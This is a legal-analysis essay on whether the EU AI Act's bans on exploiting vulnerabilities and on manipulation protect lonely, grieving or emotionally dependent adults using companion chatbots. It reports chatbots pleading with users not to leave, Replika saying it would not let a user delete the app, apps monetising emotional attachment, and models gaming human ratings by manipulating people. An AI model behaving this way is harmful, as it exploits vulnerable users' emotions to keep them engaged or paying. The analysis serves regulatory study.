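# Loneliness, grief and emotional dependence under Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act

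## What the ban says and how its wording was chosen

Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in ways that lead to serious harm. The ban covers only vulnerabilities that stem from age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Critics object that this list leaves out many of the people companion chatbots attract, namely adults who are lonely, grieving, or emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

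The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk. Low-risk systems are largely unregulated, high-risk systems must meet requirements, and Article 5 bans a short list of practices. Two of those bans concern influence over people's behaviour. Article 5(1)(b), the exploitation ban, protects people with particular vulnerabilities. Article 5(1)(a), the manipulation ban, prohibits harmful subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, whoever the user is.

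### Companion chatbots and their users

A companion chatbot is one that a company markets, or a person uses, for continuing friendship, romance or emotional support. In *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) give Character.AI and Replika as popular examples. According to the briefing, users can customise their companion, and the exchanges resemble human relationships closely enough for strong attachments to form. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT also fits this definition when someone uses it every evening for company.

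Some fairly ordinary design features encourage this attachment. The software stores details from earlier conversations and uses them in later ones, so a widow who mentioned her husband's name in March may find the chatbot using it in April. It also answers in a tone that matches the mood of the user's message. A name, a face or voice, and first-person talk about emotions make the product seem human. It is available at any hour, and the user doesn't have to support it in return. None of these features is unlawful in itself, and many users may benefit from them. The legal difficulty is that a company could use the same features that comfort a grieving user to keep her talking or paying.

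It is hard to say how many people this concerns. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by an international group of experts, puts the users of companion apps in the tens of millions. It also cites an estimate by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment. That is about 1,500 in every million, which can be a large number of people on a service of ChatGPT's size.

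The estimate does not measure emotional dependence, a strong, hard-to-control need for the chatbot that persists even though it harms the user. Someone can be very attached to a chatbot without being harmed. The estimate also does not show whether the attachment grew out of earlier loneliness or out of using the chatbot. It comes from a general-purpose service, and the share could be much higher on apps that people install for companionship. It also does not separate users whom the exploitation ban may protect, such as teenagers, from the adults at the centre of the criticism.

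### The four conditions

Article 5(1)(b) applies where an AI system exploits "any of the vulnerabilities" of a person or a specific group "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The system must also have "the objective, or the effect, of materially distorting" a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else.

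The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), or the Guidelines for short, divide this sentence into four conditions:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability due to one of the listed grounds.
3. The exploitation has the aim or the effect of materially distorting behaviour.
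4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to cause it.

All four conditions must hold at once, and there must be a plausible causal link from the exploitation, through the change in behaviour, to the harm. The ban therefore does not cover a chatbot that exploits a listed vulnerability without changing what the user does, or one whose user is harmed for an unrelated reason.

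Whether a commercial companion chatbot has been placed on the market or used will seldom be in dispute. *Prohibited practices*, an online guide to Article 5 from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the Act's definition of supply, which applies "whether in return for payment or free of charge", so a free app counts as much as a subscription.

The vulnerability condition is the main limit on what the ban covers. The Act does not define "vulnerabilities", and the European Commission reads the word broadly, to include cognitive, emotional and physical susceptibility. But the words "due to" require the susceptibility to result from the person's belonging to a group defined by the listed grounds, and in the Commission's view loneliness does not meet that test.

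Exploitation does not require trickery. The Commission understands it as objectively making use of a vulnerability in a harmful way, and Article 5(1)(b) does not mention techniques. The Bundesnetzagentur's checklist for the exploitation ban repeats the one for the manipulation ban, and so wrongly requires subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. A company that relied on it would think the exploitation ban is narrower than it is.

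Material distortion means a substantial effect on behaviour that undermines free choice. Because an effect is enough, a company cannot defend itself just by showing that it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour. The manipulation ban spells out that the system must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Article 5(1)(b) lacks those words, although the European Commission refers readers to its discussion of the manipulation ban for both distortion and harm.

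Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission weighs its severity, how many people it affects, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. Short-lived, reversible effects may fall below the threshold unless they occur frequently, and this exception matters for a product people use every day. The Commission also considers cumulative effects and the person's existing state as part of the context.

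To assess likely future harm, the European Commission asks whether the company could reasonably have foreseen it and whether it took suitable precautions. Harm from outside factors that the company could neither control nor foresee does not count. The Commission's example is a person who becomes depressed because of events in their private life that are outside their interactions with the system and unknown to the provider. Companion chatbots fit that example badly because people tell them about bereavements and break-ups. The event may well be in the chat log, which would make it harder for a provider to argue that it had no way of knowing.

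### Enforcement and the weight of the Guidelines

The ban began to apply on 2 February 2025. The Act's chapter on penalties has a separate starting date, as the German occupational safety and standards body KAN set out in *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), so fines became possible only on 2 August 2025. A company that breaches Article 5 now risks a fine of up to EUR 35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is the Act's top tier of penalties. *Chapter II*, an unofficial online guide that includes the 2026 changes to the Act, gives the same maximum.

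National market surveillance authorities, which police product rules in each member state, were initially responsible for enforcement. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, so a relative of the user or a consumer organisation could do so. If a case has effects across borders, the authority must inform the Commission and the other member states, and the Commission can decide whether the practice is prohibited.

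In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved part of this work to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The amended Article 75 makes the AI Office solely responsible where the same company or corporate group develops both a general-purpose AI model and the system that runs on it. The AI Office is also solely responsible for AI systems within the very large platforms and search engines designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. ChatGPT would come under the AI Office because its maker also trains the underlying model. A small companion app that runs on an unrelated company's model would generally stay with a national authority, so two regulators could answer the same question about lonely users differently.

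Both would start from the Guidelines, which do not bind them. The Act required the European Commission to write guidance on the prohibitions, and the Commission published it on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. In February the Commission approved the content of a draft; according to the Bundesnetzagentur, versions in all official EU languages have been available since 29 July 2025. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission describes its examples as indicative and expects authorities to assess each case on its facts.

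In practice the Guidelines probably have more influence than "non-binding" suggests. The Commission wants national authorities to draw on them so that similar cases end in similar results, and a company planning a product has little other official guidance. The Commission also argues that the scope of the bans "should be interpreted narrowly", because breaches of Article 5 attract the highest fines and the bans interfere most with the freedom of others. A regulator who stretched the listed grounds to cover a lonely adult would be departing from that advice as well as from the specific passage on loneliness, though the Court could still read the grounds that broadly.

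### How the list of grounds changed

The Commission's original proposal, of 21 April 2021, protected only "a specific group of persons due to their age, physical or mental disability". The Official Journal prints it beside the amendments that the European Parliament adopted two years later. The proposal was narrower than the final ban in other ways too. The system had to exploit the vulnerability "in order to" distort behaviour, so an unintended effect would not have been enough, and only physical or psychological harm counted.

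*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2022) reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, extended the ban in its compromise text to people who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation. The governments' permanent representatives agreed unanimously on 18 November 2022 to send that compromise to ministers, before Parliament had voted.

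Parliament went further on 14 June 2023, when it voted by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a position that also covered "known or predicted personality traits". Its Amendment 216 applied to any vulnerability of a person or a specific group, "including" characteristics such as personality traits, social or economic situation, age, and physical or mental ability. These characteristics look like examples, so a vulnerability that was not among them could still have counted. The drafting is clumsy (a comma seems to be missing from the list), but the European Parliament's own summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, supports this reading because it introduces the characteristics with "in particular".

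The final Act of 2024 went back to a closed list. Like Parliament's version, it protects individuals as well as groups, treats an effect on behaviour as sufficient, and requires "significant" harm without limiting it to physical or psychological injury. But it replaced "including" with "due to" and dropped personality traits. It also requires a "specific" social or economic situation. Parliament's amendment did not attach that word to this ground, and the Commission now relies on it to exclude loneliness.

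For lonely or grieving adults, the loss of "including" may have mattered more than the more noticeable deletion of personality traits. Grief is an experience and would be hard to classify as a personality trait. Loneliness can last for years, but it also often follows from circumstances such as a move or a divorce. Under Parliament's wording, a lawyer for a lonely or grieving user could have argued that the list was open and that no listed characteristic was needed. A user with a lasting tendency towards emotional dependence might have had a claim directly under personality traits.

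The drafts do not explain why the negotiators removed the phrase. The Commission's proposal, the Council's compromise and Parliament's position all predate the final negotiations, so they record only where each institution started. Comparing them with the final text shows that the legislature had broader wording before it and enacted a narrower version. A court could treat that as a reason not to read the broader wording back in. It would be a weaker basis for claiming that the legislature considered lonely adults and decided against protecting them, because none of the versions mentions loneliness.

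The legislature had another opportunity to change the wording of Article 5(1)(a) and (b) in 2026, but left it unchanged. In May, Negreiro and Anaç told members of Parliament that the EU had no legal framework specific to AI companions, though the AI Act and other laws might apply. Six weeks later, the European Parliament and Council amended Article 5, citing technological and societal developments since the Act's adoption. They added two prohibitions, one on AI systems that generate realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their consent and one on those that generate child sexual abuse material. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), by the law firm Abreu Advogados, gave 2 December 2026 as the date from which both would apply.

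## Why loneliness and grief fall outside the three listed grounds

The legislature did not change the wording of Article 5(1)(b) in 2026, so it still covers a lonely or bereaved adult only if they fall under one of the grounds in the closed list of 2024. The European Commission interprets that list in paragraphs 101 to 112 of the Guidelines. Grief would easily qualify under the broad meaning that paragraph 102 gives to "vulnerabilities", because a grieving person may find it harder to judge an offer or end a conversation.

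Loneliness and grief are hard to bring within the ban because the words "due to" require the vulnerability to result from a listed ground. Under paragraph 103, the ban does not cover the exploitation of any other vulnerable group. A regulator therefore has to ask whether the user belongs to a listed group and whether the vulnerability the chatbot exploits comes from belonging to it.

Loneliness can still matter under this test if it results from one of the listed grounds. In paragraph 112, the Commission describes a chatbot for a general audience that includes some migrants. The chatbot detects their insecurity and discontent and pushes them towards extremist views. The Commission treats this as an example of the third ground even though the chatbot was not designed for migrants. By the same logic, a companion chatbot that exploited the isolation of a newly arrived refugee could come within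 the list, but not one that exploited loneliness unrelated to any of the three grounds.

The Commission justifies the list by saying that people in these groups are generally less able to recognise or resist exploitation. In paragraph 113 it adds that they cannot protect themselves "as other adults might do". Grieving adults may be unable to do so either, and someone three weeks after a funeral may be easier to exploit than a healthy 70-year-old. But the listed grounds depend on the source of a susceptibility, however strong it is.

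### Grief and "grievances"

A healthy middle-aged adult who is lonely or grieving is unlikely to qualify on grounds of age or disability, so the main question is whether the third ground, a specific social or economic situation, applies. In paragraph 109, the Commission takes "specific" to mean "a legal status or membership to a specific vulnerable social or economic group", rather than something unique to an individual. Recital 29, in the Act's preamble, gives extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples. The Commission mainly means lasting characteristics, though it accepts that temporary unemployment, over-indebtedness or migration status may count.

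It then rules out "situations such as grievances or loneliness that may be experienced by any person", because they are "not specific from a socio-economic perspective". Exploiting them may still breach the manipulation ban.

The English text names loneliness and "grievance", which means a complaint or a sense of unfair treatment, but not grief. "Grievance" may be a slip for "grief", which would fit better with loneliness. It may also be deliberate, since the Commission worries elsewhere in the Guidelines about chatbots that radicalise discontented people and may have wanted to make clear that a grudge is not a social situation. The other language versions might show which was intended. The answer would make little practical difference, because the Commission's reason for placing loneliness outside the ban applies equally to grief, since almost everyone, rich or poor, eventually loses someone.

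The reasoning has weak points. Anyone can lose a job or fall into debt too, yet both may count as grounds. The socio-economic element must separate them from loneliness, but here the Commission has altered the Act's wording. Article 5(1)(b) refers to a "social or economic situation", while the Commission mostly writes "socio-economic", which suggests that a situation needs some economic dimension. On the Act's own words, a purely social situation should be enough, and living alone after a death, with no family nearby, is arguably one. Bello y Villarino (2025), in *Civil Law Remedies as Tools for Regulatory Guidance and Enforcement*, highlights recital 29's reference to a situation "likely to make those persons more vulnerable to exploitation". This may help the argument a little, since bereavement can plainly have that effect.

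A widowed user could also rely on her legal status. Widowhood is a civil status in many legal systems, and the Commission accepts that a legal status can be "specific". But she would have to show that her susceptibility comes from being a widow, and a court may see no difference between that and ordinary grief. The argument also does not help someone who has lost a parent or a friend.

### One user, with one fact changed at a time

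Whether Article 5(1)(b) applies depends heavily on facts unrelated to the chatbot's design. Suppose a 45-year-old man with a steady job and no diagnosis has recently lost his sister. He pays for a companion chatbot, and whenever he tries to leave, it generates messages pleading with him to stay. He sleeps badly, stops seeing friends and upgrades to a more expensive subscription.

On the Commission's reading, the exploitation ban does not protect him because his grief does not stem from his age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. This holds even if the company designed the pleading for grieving people and the harm is serious. The table below changes one fact at a time and keeps the chatbot the same.

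| Changed fact | Relevant ground | Does the user come within it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | No |
| Aged 16 | Age | Yes |
| Aged 78 and isolated | Age | Probably, if the susceptibility comes from ageing |
| Long-term depression | Disability | Yes, if the condition meets the legal definition |
| Over-indebted | Specific social or economic situation | Only if the chatbot exploits a weakness that comes from the debt |

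The 16-year-old is the easiest case. The Commission treats everyone under 18 as a child and considers children particularly prone to forming attachments to AI. In paragraph 116 it describes a system close to this product, with a human-like design and simulated emotions that foster unhealthy attachment in children. The research it cites there includes a study of emotional dependence on Replika. That app's minimum age is 18, according to a report on companion chatbots by BEUC, the European consumer organisation, and DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic at the French university SciencesPo. So some of the evidence for protecting children from such attachment comes from a product meant for adults.

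The answer is less certain for the 78-year-old. The Act sets no threshold for old age, and the Commission does not assume that every older person is vulnerable. It writes in paragraph 106 that older people "might" have reduced cognitive capacities or struggle with complex technology, which can expose them to scams or coercion. It adds in paragraph 117 that many older people experience frustration and isolation, which a system may exploit to manipulate them more effectively. That supports including a 78-year-old who can no longer get out or whose friends have died. A regulator might hesitate if the user is mentally sharp and his grief is the same as the 45-year-old's.

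Whether depression counts as a disability depends on the definition the Act borrows from Directive (EU) 2019/882, on the accessibility of products and services. *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act* (Galli and Novelli, 2024) explains that the Directive covers long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairments. The impairment must also be one that may, together with various barriers, hinder someone's full and equal participation in society. Long-term depression can meet that definition, but a few terrible months after a death probably cannot. The definition does not mention a diagnosis, though proving an impairment without one would be difficult. Grief that turns into a lasting disorder might eventually qualify, but the user could then gain protection long after the chatbot had begun to harm him.

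The variant with a user in debt is the most awkward. His debt may put him in a listed group, but the chatbot's pleading still exploits his grief, which is unrelated to the debt. The exploitation would be linked to his debt if the chatbot pushed expensive credit at him, or if debt had cut him off from other people and the chatbot exploited that isolation. Otherwise, the ban would not protect him even if he belonged to a listed group.

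Falling within a listed ground meets only one of the four conditions. The regulator must still find material distortion and significant harm. An extra ten minutes of conversation would hardly be enough, but months of lost sleep or heavy spending might be. Belonging to a listed group also helps to show significant harm. In paragraph 115, the Commission writes that a risk acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children and the other listed groups, and it recommends precaution where the risk is uncertain.

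Even a successful case about the 16-year-old might not help the adult, because the company could respond by barring minors and leaving the pleading in place for everyone else.

### What a fixed list misses

SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC object that the Act protects people who formally belong to a group but neglects individual, possibly temporary, vulnerabilities. They point out that the Act excludes people in states of loneliness or "grievance" (the Commission's word), whom they consider virtually the most targeted by AI companions. Temporary disabilities may be excluded too. DIGILAW and BEUC define vulnerable users more broadly, by age, health, social or economic condition, or cognitive state, citing Rebrean and Malgieri's *Vulnerability in the EU AI Act* (2025), a conference paper on how to interpret the concept.

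The point about temporary states is right for disability, where the definition requires a long-term impairment, but it needs qualifying for the third ground, a specific social or economic situation. There, the kind of situation matters more than its duration, so someone who has been out of work for three months may qualify, while someone who has been lonely for ten years does not.

According to *Human vulnerability in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), an Oxford University Press blog post written before the Guidelines appeared, the wording also excludes victims of gender-based violence, employees, patients without disabilities, gamblers and people with addictions. People with addictions are the closest of these groups to users with emotional dependence. The post accepts that a broad reading of "specific social situation" could include them, but considers the definition of disability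 too strict to cover them. That may be a little too firm, because a severe dependence that lasts for years could conceivably amount to a long-term mental impairment, though most cases would not come close.

A longer list might not solve the problem. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue on ethical grounds that no list of vulnerable groups can be complete, and they count bereaved people among the possible additions. People can also become vulnerable within months, after a divorce or a lost job. Xu and colleagues describe a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse, and ask which category should apply. This example is less of a problem for the exploitation ban than their criticism implies, because one listed ground is enough and the Commission accepts that vulnerabilities can accumulate. Their criticism applies more strongly to a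 user who fits no category. They would still keep group-based protection for minors, because some risks to minors never show up in a conversation.

*The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027, in press) raises a harder problem, which it calls emergent vulnerability. This is a susceptibility created by using the chatbot. The article observes that the law usually protects vulnerable people by group, by capacity (as with children's limited maturity) or by context (as with consumer sales). In each case lawmakers have to know about the vulnerability in advance, but a companion chatbot can create a vulnerability months after the user signs up. The article cites MIT research in which people formed emotional connections with chatbots over time without setting out to find companionship.

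Suppose the 45-year-old had never lost his sister. He has plenty of friends and starts using a chatbot for recipes. A year later he talks to it for four hours a night and panics when the service is down. On the Commission's reading, he is outside the listed grounds because emotional dependence is not on the list and because the product, rather than his membership of any group, made him susceptible. Adding loneliness and grief to Article 5(1)(b) would not necessarily help him, because he was neither lonely nor grieving when he began.

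A child's attachment may develop only through use, but the child's susceptibility to it comes from age, which is one of the listed grounds. The objection that a fixed list cannot capture vulnerability that emerges during use is therefore strongest for adults outside the listed groups. Teo and colleagues also note that a company may not have intended the harm, since a language model's outputs are partly unpredictable. This matters less here because the exploitation ban does not require intent.

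### Whether talking to a chatbot is a "social situation"

In 2024, before the Guidelines, Galli and Novelli of the University of Bologna proposed a way to cover such users without amending the Act. They accept that the list of grounds seems exhaustive, but argue that every interaction between a person and an AI system inherently involves some vulnerability. How much depends on the system's design, including its purpose, where people use it, how autonomous it is, how it communicates and what it looks like. Systems that offer emotional support can lead users to rely on them too heavily and neglect human relationships, and systems in the home can create particularly intimate bonds.

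Galli and Novelli base their legal interpretation on sociology and social psychology, where a "social situation" is a setting in which people interact and form relationships. They draw on a well-known account by Michael Argyle, Adrian Furnham and Jean Ann Graham, who break such situations down into features such as goals, rules, roles, setting and language. A conversation with a chatbot has these features too. The chatbot may take the role of companion and the user that of a dependent, and they exchange messages in an environment the company has designed. Galli and Novelli conclude that "specific social situation" is flexible enough to include such conversations. Under this reading, companies would have to assess how their own design makes users vulnerable.

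This reading suits emergent vulnerability well because the relationship with the chatbot would be the situation that makes the user susceptible. The user would not need to be old, ill, poor or bereaved.

This reading, however, conflicts with paragraph 109 of the Guidelines, because talking to a chatbot is neither a legal status nor membership of a vulnerable group, and anyone can do it. The Guidelines do not bind the courts, so the reading's fit with the Act itself matters more, but it has problems there too. The examples in recital 29 are positions in society, such as extreme poverty, whereas Galli and Novelli use "situation" to mean an encounter. Their reading is also too broad. If every interaction with an AI system is a specific social situation, every user is in one, so the word "specific" would exclude nobody and the Act would not need to mention age or disability.

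The argument might do better if a court limited it to long, companion-like relationships in which the user has already become dependent. That would give the word "specific" some meaning, but the court would still have to go well beyond the recital's examples.

### The case for a narrow reading

The Commission generally advises interpreting the bans narrowly, partly because the fines are so large. A company facing such fines should be able to tell in advance what the law forbids. The contrast with Article 7 also supports a narrow reading of Article 5. Article 7 guides the Commission when it adds to the list of high-risk systems, and it refers to people in a vulnerable position "in particular" because of their status, authority, knowledge, circumstances or age, which leaves room for other causes. An Oxford University Press publication suggests that Article 5 is tighter because it prohibits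 practices outright, so its list should be clear and foreseeable. Article 7 also shows that the legislature could write an open list when it wanted one. A post on the blog Transformative Private Law goes further and warns that, without clearer limits, "vulnerability" may do more harm than good as a legal label.

Predictability is a good reason to reject the broadest reading of "social situation", but a weaker reason to exclude a bereaved user. A company cannot readily see a user's disability or debts either, yet both may count, and a bereaved user may well mention the death in the chat. The third ground is also already unclear, as Oxford University Press acknowledges.

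National regulators have little encouragement to depart from the Commission's view. The Danish digital agency's guidance on the exploitation ban (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der udnytter særlige sårbarheder*) starts from the same three grounds. Bello y Villarino doubts that regulators could examine enough individual cases anyway, because hundreds or thousands of AI systems could exploit people. He would let private lawsuits, especially collective ones, help determine where exploitation begins. His model is a 1908 Spanish usury law, under which a lender also faces a fine once courts have annulled three of its contracts.

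If a bereaved user brought a civil claim, a national court could ask the Court of Justice what "a specific social or economic situation" means. The Court could adopt the Commission's explanation or decide that the "or" allows a purely social situation to count. Its answer would prevail over paragraph 109.

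## Whether the ban on manipulation protects the same users

Lonely or bereaved adults have to rely on the manipulation ban in Article 5(1)(a) unless the Court of Justice reads the third ground more broadly. The European Commission says only that this ban "may" cover such cases. Nobody has to show that the user is old, disabled or poor, but a regulator has to prove more about what the chatbot did and how it affected the user.

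### What a regulator must prove

Both bans require material distortion and significant harm. Under the ban on manipulation, a regulator must also show that the system used a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique, and that the technique appreciably impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission understands "appreciably" to mean substantially.

According to paragraph 113 of the Guidelines, the exploitation ban lacks the impairment condition because the listed groups already have a reduced capacity for informed decisions. For everyone else, including the 45-year-old who has just lost his sister, a regulator has to show that the system reduced that capacity. The law starts from the assumption that his judgement is intact, although grief may already have weakened it.

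In *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, a doctoral thesis in law, Boine (2025) attacks that assumption. She argues that the Act protects people with impaired capacity and neglects everyone else, although research on cognitive bias shows that companies can sway anyone's judgement. She also points to a draft of the Act that leaked in April 2021, shortly before the official proposal. It would have banned AI that uses information about people to target their "vulnerabilities or special circumstances" to their detriment. A recent death in the family would surely have been a special circumstance, but the Commission dropped the wording from the official proposal.

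*The AI Act Manipulation Gap* (Boine, 2025), a law review article, calls the Act's provisions on manipulation "critically under-inclusive" because they focus on subliminal techniques and purposeful manipulation. The Commission's Guidelines address part of this criticism by interpreting "purposefully" broadly, but they cannot remove the impairment condition, which is in the Act itself.

### Which ban applies

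Some chatbots could fall under either ban. In paragraph 125, the Commission tells regulators to look at the dominant aspect of the exploitation. The manipulation ban takes precedence if the system works on people regardless of their particular vulnerabilities. The exploitation ban applies if the system targets one of the listed groups or aims to exploit their vulnerabilities. For vulnerable people outside the list, such as the 45-year-old, the manipulation ban may apply if a purposefully manipulative practice takes advantage of their weaknesses.

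Under this division, a chatbot that pleads with every user who tries to leave seems to fall under the manipulation ban even when the user is 16, so the regulator would also have to prove impairment. The Commission probably did not intend this, since it applies the exploitation ban to a general-audience chatbot that radicalises migrants. Neither ban's wording excludes the other, so a cautious regulator would rely on both.

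### Whether pleading is a manipulative technique

The 45-year-old's strongest arguments concern technique. The Commission defines purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence behaviour in a way that undermines autonomy and free choice. They typically exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or "situational factors". One of the Commission's examples is a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data. Messages that plead with a grieving man whenever he tries to leave fit the Commission's description well, especially if they mention his sister. They are not subliminal, because he can read them, but the ban can also protect a user who notices the attempt to influence him and cannot resist it.

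The pleading may also be deceptive, which the Commission takes to mean presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. If the chatbot writes that it will be lonely without him, that is presumably false. The company would reply that he knows he is talking to software and takes such lines as fiction. Whether the pleading was deceptive would depend on what he believed, and he may not be sure himself.

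The ban can apply even if the company intended none of this. Paragraph 69 explains that a system may learn manipulative behaviour from its training data, or from training on human ratings, which a model can sometimes "game" by manipulating people. A company therefore cannot defend itself by showing that no employee wrote or requested a pleading message. Manipulation is exempt if it is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. One strange message among thousands might qualify. A plea every time a user tries to leave would be hard to call incidental, and a company that knew about the pleas and did nothing could not use the exception if significant harm was likely.

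The company might also point to a label telling users that their companion is an AI. In paragraph 71, the Commission treats visible disclosure as a measure that reduces the risk of deception, although it accepts in a footnote that some techniques may have significant effects despite such notices. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that labels can deepen trust. He cites a study funded by Meta in which people were more likely to trust an application when they knew they were dealing with AI. He acknowledges that the evidence is mixed, since participants in some other studies were more distrustful of advice they knew came from an algorithm. In any case, a label would do little for the 45-year-old, who has not mistaken the chatbot for a person.

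Finally, the company could argue that the messages are lawful persuasion, which the Commission distinguishes from manipulation in paragraphs 127 to 131. Someone who persuades may appeal to emotions, but is open about their aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to choose. Persuasion also tends to benefit both sides, whereas manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. A friendly "see you tomorrow" is presumably persuasion at most, but repeated pleading that keeps a tired man awake is much harder to defend as persuasion.

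His position would be weaker if he had chosen a clingy companion, because he would arguably have agreed to some clinging. According to SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC, users of the companion apps they examined can adjust the chatbot's personality, attachment style or mood. But the Commission considers that people do not choose freely if they are unaware of a technique or its impact.

### What tests of real apps found

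Evidence that commercial apps behave like this is limited. DIGILAW and BEUC tested three apps over six weeks in December 2025 and January 2026, using simulated users with different vulnerabilities in unscripted sessions of about 30 minutes. "Mark", who wanted a girlfriend-like companion, used Replika. "Maya", who sought advice on her mental health and a violent relationship, used Character.AI. "Anna", a minor, used Snapchat's My AI.

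Replika came closest to the hypothetical app. It awarded points for every message, with more for longer and bolder ones, and rewarded users for returning each day. Although Mark had left it in "friend" mode, it began to flirt and proposed dates. Prompts to buy the paid version became more frequent when emotional or sexual engagement was high. But Replika did not explicitly encourage Mark to isolate himself, and it gave him helpline details when he confirmed suicidal thoughts.

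On Character.AI, a "therapist" character presented itself as an adequate source of support, and the service emailed Maya to bring her back after a period of inactivity. My AI, by contrast, refused romantic conversation and repeatedly referred Anna to trusted adults and professional services.

The same report claims that AI companions violate Article 5(1)(a) "by virtue of their design and functionalities". This claim is based mainly on previously reported incidents and is too broad for the report's own test results, given how My AI behaved. The tests alone also could not establish a breach. Simulated users cannot become dependent or lose months of sleep, so the testers could observe techniques but not material distortion or significant harm. Each persona used only one chatbot, so some apparent differences between the apps may be due to the personas. The testers also warn that chatbots change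 quickly and that results are hard to reproduce. Their executive summary describes Article 5's applicability to companions as limited, which is more cautious than their legal claim.

The tests do support a narrower criticism of Replika, that it makes money from emotional intensity. Paragraph 82 of the Guidelines gives a similar example, in which a chatbot's design exploits users' "emotional dependency" in advertisements. But that chatbot pushes people into significantly harmful financial decisions, and an ordinary subscription may not be expensive enough to cause significant harm.

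Boine gives an anecdote closer to the 45-year-old's situation. She brought up deleting Replika in three conversations with it. In one, it replied "I won't let you delete the app", and it kept refusing after she wrote that it was hurting her. She had read about this behaviour online and was looking for it, so her chats show that Replika could generate such messages but not how often ordinary users receive them.

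### Proving an impaired decision

The Commission says in paragraph 79 that an informed decision requires people to understand their options, the risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. This helps the 45-year-old, who may know that he is talking to software but not that its pleas tend to keep people online.

Although his grief does not bring him within the exploitation ban, it can help him prove a breach of the manipulation ban. Regulators should normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would respond, an approach the Commission borrows from consumer law. If the company targets bereaved people, that means an average bereaved person. Paragraph 81 also allows regulators to examine the effect on a specific individual, for instance where the manipulation is highly personalised.

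The upgrade to a more expensive subscription is the easiest decision to examine because it has a date and a price. A regulator can ask whether he would have paid without the pleading, and might find the answer in the company's own records, particularly if the company had compared users who received such messages with users who did not. The regulator would not need to prove that the full effect had already occurred, because the Commission accepts sufficient evidence that the system is capable of causing it.

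The lost sleep and lost friends are harder to bring under the ban, because he never decided to give up his friends. He stayed in one evening to talk to the chatbot, then another, until his friends stopped calling. Teo and colleagues, who described emergent vulnerability, object that a test built around decisions is poorly suited to relationships, and gradual withdrawal like this supports their objection.

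The Commission refers to people who "behave in a way" they otherwise would not, as well as to decisions, which eases the problem a little. A regulator could also treat each abandoned attempt to leave the chat as a decision. But Article 5(1)(a) itself requires the impairment to cause a "decision", and a strict court might count only the upgrade as one.

In one respect, though, the manipulation ban suits emotional dependence better than the exploitation ban, because its protection does not depend on the source of the user's susceptibility. The man who became dependent after asking a chatbot for recipes is protected on the same terms as anyone else.

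### Two companion apps in the Guidelines

The Guidelines give two similar examples of companion apps, but the Commission treats them differently. The app in paragraph 88 uses human-like features and emotional cues to influence users' feelings and opinions. It makes them emotionally dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may cause significant harm, such as suicidal behaviour. The Commission uses it to illustrate psychological harm under the manipulation ban.

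The app in paragraph 134 also has a human-like design. It uses affective computing (technology that detects or simulates emotions) and makes users more engaged. But it does not use other manipulative or deceptive practices that are reasonably likely to cause serious harm or "unhealthy attachment and dependency". The Commission places it outside both bans.

The apps differ mainly in their likely effects on users. A company therefore cannot tell from a list of features whether its product is lawful, and has to find out how the product affects people. DIGILAW and BEUC object that the distinction indirectly allows manipulation up to a certain threshold. They are right, but the threshold comes from the Act's own requirement of significant harm. DIGILAW and BEUC also want psychological harm to count without a link to physical injury. The Commission already lists psychological harm as a separate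 type, although an example that ends in suicidal behaviour may lead regulators to expect equally serious harm.

It is unclear whether emotional dependence can be a significant harm in itself. Paragraph 134 mentions dependency alongside serious harms, which suggests that it might be. In paragraph 88, the significant harm results from dependence. The answer could decide the 45-year-old's case, because he is not suicidal.

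The Commission gives him some help in paragraph 90, where it writes that addictive design can lead to anxiety and depression, which may in turn cause insomnia, and that harms can aggravate one another. If his condition lasted for months, he would have a respectable argument, though a regulator could still reasonably decide that it fell short. If the app never pleaded with him, and he became dependent simply because it was warm and always available, the company would have a good chance of falling within paragraph 134.

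### Slow harm and its causes

Krook doubts that the Act will prevent harm that builds up over long conversations. A chatbot can reinforce someone's low mood for weeks, months or years through exchanges that each seem insignificant. In 2023, a Belgian man died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza, and his widow holds the chatbot responsible. Krook thinks it would be difficult to attribute the death to the chatbot alone, because the man was already in despair. Krook also describes proof of purposeful manipulation as an "exceptionally high bar".

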